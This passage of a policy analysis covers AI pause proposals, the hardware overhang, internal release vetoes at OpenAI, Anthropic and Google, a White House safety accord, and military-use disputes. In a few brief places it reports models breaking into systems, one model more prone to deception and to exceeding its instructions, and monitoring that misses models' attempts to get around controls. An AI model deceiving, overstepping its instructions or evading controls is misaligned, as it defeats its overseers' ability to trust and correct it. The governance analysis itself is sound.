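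California judges also tend to decline to decide complicated questions of economic policy under this law. The companies can point out that the legislature considered this question and chose to require disclosure. SB 53 does not clearly permit every release, so it probably doesn't defeat the suit outright, but it gives a cautious judge a good reason to leave the matter to lawmakers. The companies could also argue that an order against publishing a model's answers would be a prior restraint on speech.

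The cost of security could be another obstacle. If the plaintiffs want a freeze before trial, California law requires them to post security for the companies' losses in case the freeze turns out to be wrong. At a hypothetical $100 million a day, losses over a one-year case would total $36.5 billion. A judge could set a much lower figure, but the companies would then bear most of the risk of a mistaken order.

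The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The suit will probably not produce a pause. But if it survives the companies' first attempt to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about risk, which might matter more to legislators than an injunction would have.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused some of their own research before. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They did not ask for a pause on other experiments, but they advised careful thought before inserting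 other animal DNA.

The 1974 request that scientists pause some recombinant DNA experiments had no legal force, but historians know of no violation. It worked because the signatories were leaders in the field, and several were giving up their own experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk, but still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model in June 1976, which bound the researchers it funded. The NIH relaxed them within a few years as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than feared.

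Compliance was weaker once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the material and repeated the work with certified carrier DNA. AI developers' position is much closer to that of the insulin team than to that of Berg's colleagues in 1974, who had no products to sell and published most of their work.

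The second pause worked through federal funding. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It only asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily, and it had no authority over private or foreign funding.

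The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH reviewed them and let ten proceed. Agencies could also make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them. The process took more than three years and included an outside risk study of about 1,000 pages and two rounds of advice from a federal board.

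The question of which research the pause covered caused trouble for much longer. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project by EcoHealth Alliance, which funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, but required the group to report any modified virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which the group disputed. An AI pause would have a worse version of this problem if developers decided for themselves whether it covered their training runs.

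The 1974 pause is the more useful model for scope because it covered only particular experiments and let other research in the field continue. An AI equivalent might halt fully automated AI research but not the training of every large model. The authority behind either pause is harder to copy because AI companies don't depend on research grants, so the government would need a statute or conditions in its contracts with them. The gain-of-function pause also suggests how long it can take to write the rules that would end a pause. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar pause now and the rules took as long, it would last until about 2030.

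### Chips that pile up during a pause

Chip factories can keep running during a pause on training. Suppose that computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and that the largest training run always uses the same share of it. Without a pause, the largest run would grow by about 8 percent a month. With a six-month pause, its size stays fixed until the pause ends, and the next run can then be about 1.6 times as large (2.5^0.5). Critics of pauses call the capacity that builds up in the meantime a hardware overhang.

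The first training run after a pause is no larger than it would have been without one, but developers reach that size in a single step, without the intermediate models whose tests might have warned them of trouble. The delay also doesn't last. A pause that began in January would postpone the models due in spring, but by the end of the year developers could have the same models they would have had without it.

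Training methods may also improve during the pause, since researchers can test ideas in small runs. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Combined with the 2.5-fold yearly gain from chips, that would multiply developers' effective training compute by 2.5 × 2.8 = 7 a year.

| Length of training pause | Growth in chips | Growth in chips and methods |
|---|---|---|
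| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 7 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 343 times |

The last row is almost certainly too high. Companies would keep buying chips through a short pause, because they order far ahead and can use the chips to run existing models for customers. Few would keep buying at the same rate for three years without knowing whether training would ever resume. The jump would also be smaller if developers were short of good data or new ideas rather than compute, because extra chips would then help them little. But a company that saved its training budget during the pause could spend it on even more chips, and its first run afterward could then be larger than it would have been without a pause.

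A pause on training could also cap installed chips, so that developers restart with no more capacity than they had before. The cap would have to include chips in storage, or companies would stockpile them and install them as soon as the pause ended. The data centre bills contain roughly this kind of cap but no pause on training. Even with capacity frozen, better methods would let developers train models each year that would have needed 2.8 times as much compute the year before.

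A staged restart limits the computing power a developer may use for one training run, without restricting the chips themselves. If the regulator first allows runs as large as the largest before the pause, then raises the limit by 8 percent a month, developers stay six months behind their original path. If it raises the limit by about 16.5 percent a month instead, they catch up six months after the restart, but they have to build and test models along the way. To offset six months of improvement in methods, the first limit would have to be about 60 percent of the old maximum.

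The staged restart is cheaper because the new chips can serve customers in the meantime. But officials have to check the size of individual training runs inside the companies, whereas a cap on chips mostly requires them to track large buildings and deliveries.

### Is the time worth the cost?

People can keep using existing models during a pause, so its main cost is delaying the added benefits of the next models. If those benefits are worth $300 billion a year, again an invented figure, a six-month delay costs about $150 billion. The pause would break even if it lowered the chance of a $15 trillion catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Some of the loss is permanent even if developers catch up later, because a patient who dies waiting for a drug can't benefit from faster progress afterward.

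How much six months of safety work could lower the risk depends on the kind of work. A pause would give people time to finish slow work, such as Anthropic's longer biology studies or the harder tasks that METR needed for Mythos 5, while the results still mattered. It would help much less with dangers that appear only in models nobody has trained yet, and a jump in capabilities when development resumes could make some of the new tests obsolete within weeks.

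The bigger difficulty is that rivals may not pause. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Amodei wrote in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". In the example above, if the pause lowers the risk from American labs by 2 percentage points but raises the risk from a less careful rival by 1.5, the net reduction is half a point, which is no longer enough to justify the pause. The rival's risk would rise by less if it makes much of its progress by copying American models, because an American pause would then slow the rival too.

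Chips that pile up during a pause make the restart more dangerous, but they also help the country that paused regain its lead. A cap on chips prevents both the jump at the restart and the quick recovery. The Senate's data centre bill tries to avoid this trade-off by banning exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would slow rivals that depend on American chips, but it would also affect allies and give China's own chipmakers more customers.

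A pause has to be shorter than the lead, and officials would know the lead only roughly. If they estimate nine months but the lead is really four, a six-month pause that seemed safe would eliminate the lead. A three-month pause that officials could renew would depend less on the estimate, and developers would end it with only about 1.26 times the chips they started with.

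## Vetoes inside AI companies

Until a government imposes a pause, the decision to hold back a finished frontier model will usually come from inside the company that built it. The chief executive normally makes the final decision. An internal veto lets someone else stop a release the chief executive wants, but it is a binding limit only if an outsider can enforce it.

AI companies have tried several ways to restrict their own model releases. A safety framework sets conditions for release, though executives usually judge whether a model meets them. A board can give a committee of directors power over releases. A purpose clause in the company's charter lets directors put safety ahead of profit, and a special shareholder can choose directors who are willing to do so. An agreement with a state attorney general gives a public official a role.

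The purpose clause is more useful to directors who want to stop a release than to outsiders who want to make them stop it. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so even a small fund could now own enough shares to sue. The suit would probably fail, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved that decision.

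### What OpenAI's 2023 crisis tested

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had no vote on the board. Investors also applied heavy pressure. Four days after the firing, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

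The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but using it could have destroyed the company they were supposed to oversee. That is a good reason to doubt any veto that works only by removing the chief executive. It is a weaker reason to doubt a power to delay one model, because a delay would threaten far fewer jobs and investments.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the crisis for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. A narrower check, the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve important releases, had already failed before the crisis. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, The New York Times reported in 2024.

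### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman, who had been a member, left the committee. But the board had created the power to delay launches and could have taken it away.

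That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation and needed two attorneys general not to object. Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent is a charity. They obtained four conditions that matter for releases:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop the release of a new product.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
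- On safety and security issues, the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the rules on directors and advance notice. The condition on the mission is the most unusual. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on safety and security matters. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, calls the change a critical foundation and notes that it covers every decision by the committee's members. One weakness is that an executive could argue that a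 quick release serves the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The committee also has better information than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends OpenAI's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information the directors get, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

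Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The make-up of the boards supports his view. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people overseeing the company were mostly the people running it. The two-director rule reduces this overlap only slightly.

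The agreements protect the committee's power to block a release but don't require the committee to use it. If the committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and Altman released it anyway, an attorney general could go to court with a signed agreement and a clear breach. If the committee read the same test results and allowed the release, the attorney general would have to show that its members had violated their duties to the charity, which is much harder when experts disagree about the risk.

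### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that elects directors but carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would start by filling one of five board seats and eventually fill three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock-market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

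The trust has no vote on releases. To stop one, the trustees would have to find out about it in time and persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. Those directors could refuse, because they owe their duties to the company, not the trust. If they agreed, they would still have to outvote the other directors and order the chief executive to stop the release.

A bare majority also leaves little room for disagreement among the trust's directors. Anthropic's board had seven seats in October 2026, and the trust was entitled to fill four of them. If the other three directors favour a release, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it to block it. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. If the trust chose five of the seven directors, any four of them could block the release, and the chance of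 a block would rise to about 74 percent.

In practice, the trust was weaker than that. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. That autumn, he could have won a vote on a release even if all of the trust's directors had opposed him. The trustees could have changed this by filling the seat.

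The three directors the trust appointed were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems fair given the appointments, though a drug company's chief executive knows more than most people about holding back a product that fails its tests.

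Stockholders can also override the trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The full trust agreement is not public. Since the listing, the seven co-founders have held a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and non-founder employees have had a class of stock that votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can act against the chief executive only when the other co-founders or the employees are unwilling to back the chief executive. OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023.

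No public official has an agreement with Anthropic like those covering OpenAI. Anthropic's purpose clause is also weaker on safety. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty allows them to stop a dangerous release at shareholders' expense but does not require them to.

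### From a pause to a conditional delay

For more than two years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy placed the company under something close to a duty to pause. The first version, from September 2023, grouped models into safety levels and said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. The October 2024 version kept the principle but tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities.

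On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic may have been right that defending against such insiders was not yet worthwhile. But because it changed the standard before the release, no one outside the company could hold Opus 4 to the earlier version.

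Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced the pause commitment. It separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone, and relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. The remaining promises to delay depend mostly on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of 8 July, still has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

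Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons, according to Firstpost. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because the risk reports gave METR something to review, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's case on misalignment is more useful to the public than a pause clause the company would have deleted before it applied. But the critics are right that the clause offered little protection.

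Anthropic's executives also decide how the policy applies to a given model. The 2024 version left the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" appointed by the company, with the board and the trust kept informed. The policy gave the chief executive reasons to refuse a release but did not give anyone else the power to block one.

### Google DeepMind's internal councils

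Google DeepMind, a division of a much larger company, has the simplest arrangements. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in fields such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels should become generally available only after a corporate governance body has found the written case for its safety adequate. The bodies Google has named for these reviews, such as the AGI Safety Council, are internal. They can tell a product team to wait, but they can't overrule the Google leaders who set them up.

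The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came close to a pause commitment. If a model reached the warning thresholds before safeguards were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold or take other measures, such as running more precise tests. The February 2025 version, like Anthropic's current policy, allowed for what competitors do, since Google might adopt some protocols only if other developers did too.

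DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that year. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with no safety purpose in its charter, and its two founders hold a majority of the votes. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a full safety report, a group of British politicians accused it of breaking an international pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the politicians could do nothing more.

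| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could overrule the chief executive on a release? | The nonprofit's safety committee | A majority of the board | Alphabet's board |
| Who chooses those people? | The nonprofit's board | Mostly the trust | Shareholders, with the founders in control |
| What must they put first on safety? | The mission | Nothing; they balance several interests | Nothing specific to safety |
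| Which outsider could enforce a veto? | Two attorneys general | Nobody directly; stockholders can sue over the balance | Nobody directly |

California's SB 53 also requires all three companies, as large developers, to follow their own published frameworks until they change them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI business and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, followed by an outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive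 all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no stated penalty, and nothing in those four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of its models' attempts to get around controls. The committee should see that the company repairs the monitoring, but unless the committee intervened, the company could release its next model in the meantime. In the two-lab example, this amounts to a penalty of zero, apart from some embarrassment.

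Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. They quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation instead, and Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much trust. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

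The accord's paperwork could still put some legal pressure on directors. Delaware courts can hold directors liable if they ignore clear warnings about a risk central to the business. In 2021 a judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors over the 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee responsible for safety. A director who has read an auditor's report can't later claim ignorance. The threat is modest, because shareholders sue over losses to the company rather than the danger to everyone else, and they usually sue after the harm has happened. It would also do little at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace any director who objects too often.

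In the first follow-up, on 3 December, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

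A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one. Anthropic warned about the same problem, evaluator shopping, in June.

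### Releases that companies have held back

Companies have delayed or cancelled several releases over safety. As far as is publicly known, management made the decision in each case.

| Model | What happened | Was the company obliged to hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI published the full model nine months after announcing it | No |
| First Claude model, 2022 | Anthropic kept it in testing and released a version in March 2023 | No |
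| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI postponed it in July for more safety tests and published it in August | Not by any law |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI paused in August and released it on 3 September with stronger protections | Partly, under its own framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the October release | Possibly, under its own framework |

OpenAI's framework affected the release of GPT-6 Astra but did not prevent it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, so the company strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions before release. It also initially limited the most advanced capabilities to a group of testers. Staff may have mattered as much as the framework. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues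 that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. The employees who brought Altman back in 2023 may therefore be the strongest informal check on him, although nobody can enforce a threat to resign.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra a month before its planned launch, while its rivals kept selling their models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. OpenAI showed more restraint than the simple two-lab example would predict. That example leaves out a company's fear of harming its own customers or reputation, and OpenAI had just been through a summer of break-ins by its models.

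Jackson gives the company credit but argues that a private business should not be the one to decide. If Altman had insisted on releasing the model, the Safety and Security Committee could have stopped him, and the attorneys general could have enforced its order. If the committee had allowed the release, an attorney general would have had a harder case. Either state could have tried to show that the committee's members had violated their duties to the charity. California could also have sued over a breach of OpenAI's published framework, but OpenAI could have edited the framework first.

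There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trust or an attorney general overruling management on a release. Their powers may still have an effect, since executives may drop plans they expect to be refused, and a committee that worked well would rarely need to issue a formal order. But a committee that always agreed with management would leave the same public record. Publishing the committee's decisions, even months later, would help outsiders tell the difference.

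## Limits on military and government use

A company's internal veto can prevent a model's release, but it doesn't control what an army or intelligence agency does with the model after its release. Governments are harder to bind than companies because they usually write the rules, keep the evidence secret and often exempt themselves. Fines lose most of their effect because fining a defence ministry only moves public money from one account to another.

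Secrecy also keeps people from challenging government programmes in court. In the United States, anyone who sues over a government programme must show that it has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. Because the government kept its list of targets secret, the challengers could not prove that it would intercept their communications, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four.

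### The EU's national-security exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion, in Article 2(3), is in force and covers private contractors as well as ministries.

Suppose a police force and a domestic intelligence agency buy the same software for recognising faces in live video of a public square. The Act lets the police use it only for a few purposes, such as searching for a kidnapping victim, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority approves. If the intelligence agency uses the software solely for national security, the Act requires neither a listed purpose nor approval.

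The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the agency lends its system to the police to investigate ordinary crimes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. But someone outside the agency would have to find out about it, and the agency holds the records. The exclusion also covers only AI systems, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements for models.

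The EU AI Act exempts national security uses, and its drafters had little choice because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. National law can still impose limits. In 2020, for example, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the rules on surveillance abroad by the country's foreign intelligence service and required independent oversight. Whether anyone outside an intelligence agency checks its use of AI therefore depends on the country.

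### What binds the United States

In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to make it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy prohibits nothing specific and has no penalty, so a president could depart from it without a waiver. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have banned federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

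Even a strict rule requiring human control over nuclear launches would not cover the information used to decide on one. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist, but officers recognised the mistake. If an AI system produced a more convincing false warning, a president could make a fully human decision based on it.

For other weapons, the main rule is the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive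 the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the department to notify Congress of such waivers. Its clearest prohibition limits whose models the military can use, not how it uses them. The department must remove AI made by DeepSeek and certain other companies linked to China or other rival states, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

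| Rule | What it does | Who can waive or change it | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 act | States policy | No waiver needed; Congress can repeal it | Almost certainly nobody |
| Directive 3000.09 | Requires review | The deputy secretary can waive the review; the department can rewrite the directive | Probably nobody |
| Notice of waivers, 2026 act | Requires a report to Congress | Only Congress can change it | Probably nobody |
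| Ban on certain foreign AI, 2026 act | Forbids, with exceptions | The department can grant exceptions | Perhaps an excluded supplier |

The rules therefore leave most decisions on military AI to the department, and they leave a good deal of surveillance lawful. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not believe it needed a warrant. Whether a use is "lawful" often depends on how the agency's own lawyers read the law, and outsiders may be unable to challenge that reading.

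### The uses Anthropic refused

This is why the contract phrase "all lawful uses" led to the largest dispute so far between an AI company and a government.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

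That autumn the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

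On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors. He also warned that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

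Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with the designation and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the under secretary negotiating for the department emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

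### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one after concerns about cyberattacks through foreign suppliers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that this law is about covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

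Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from the official who was negotiating the contract, and its four pages did not discuss any milder measure.

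The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend this second designation. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

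On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

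The evidence before Lin makes part of this fear look weak. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It could train the next model to refuse certain tasks, but the department and its contractors test each new model before using it. Tests can miss a hidden behaviour, so Katsas's concern isn't absurd. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models. Only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that is a weak basis for excluding a company, even under a broader law.

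On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicted that day that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

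Neither court decided whether the department may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The judges heard about those uses only because a supplier had lost business over them. An American who feared such surveillance would probably have lacked standing to sue, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* did.

### Can a supplier's contract limit a state?

Anthropic's two restrictions were a binding limit on paper, because the company could go to court over a breach. But it couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it had no way to detect a breach.

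A contractor that sues the US government for breaking a contract can usually win money, but not a court order to stop the breach. Secrecy may prevent it from winning even money. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy disputed who was to blame for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court would not make either side pay the other, because judges could not settle the question without exposing military secrets.

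The department can also buy from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that its other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If four companies had good enough models and each had an independent 70 percent chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.7^4, or about 24 percent, so the department would find a willing supplier about three times out of four. A contract term can delay a government or make it accept a worse model, but it will rarely prevent the use altogether.

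The democratic objection to letting an AI company restrict military use is that voters can remove a president but not the company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in AFPI's response to Lin's ruling, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". No commander should have to ask a company for permission during an attack, yet according to the department's negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions.

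The reply is that a company that declines to sell a product for two uses isn't commanding anyone. The department could still choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument that officials answer to voters is also weaker for secret surveillance than for war, because voters can't punish officials for a programme they don't know about, and the targets would include the officials' political opponents.

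Thayer is right about who should set the limits, but that is a reason for Congress to write them into law. Until Congress does, "all lawful uses" leaves the choice mostly to the department's officials and lawyers. Thayer also agrees that a company may decline the terms, and his argument doesn't justify punishing one that does.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, member states ended their review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United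 States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

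The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but any state that dislikes the draft can still block it in 2028. The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of a new one too.

### What would make a limit on a state effective?

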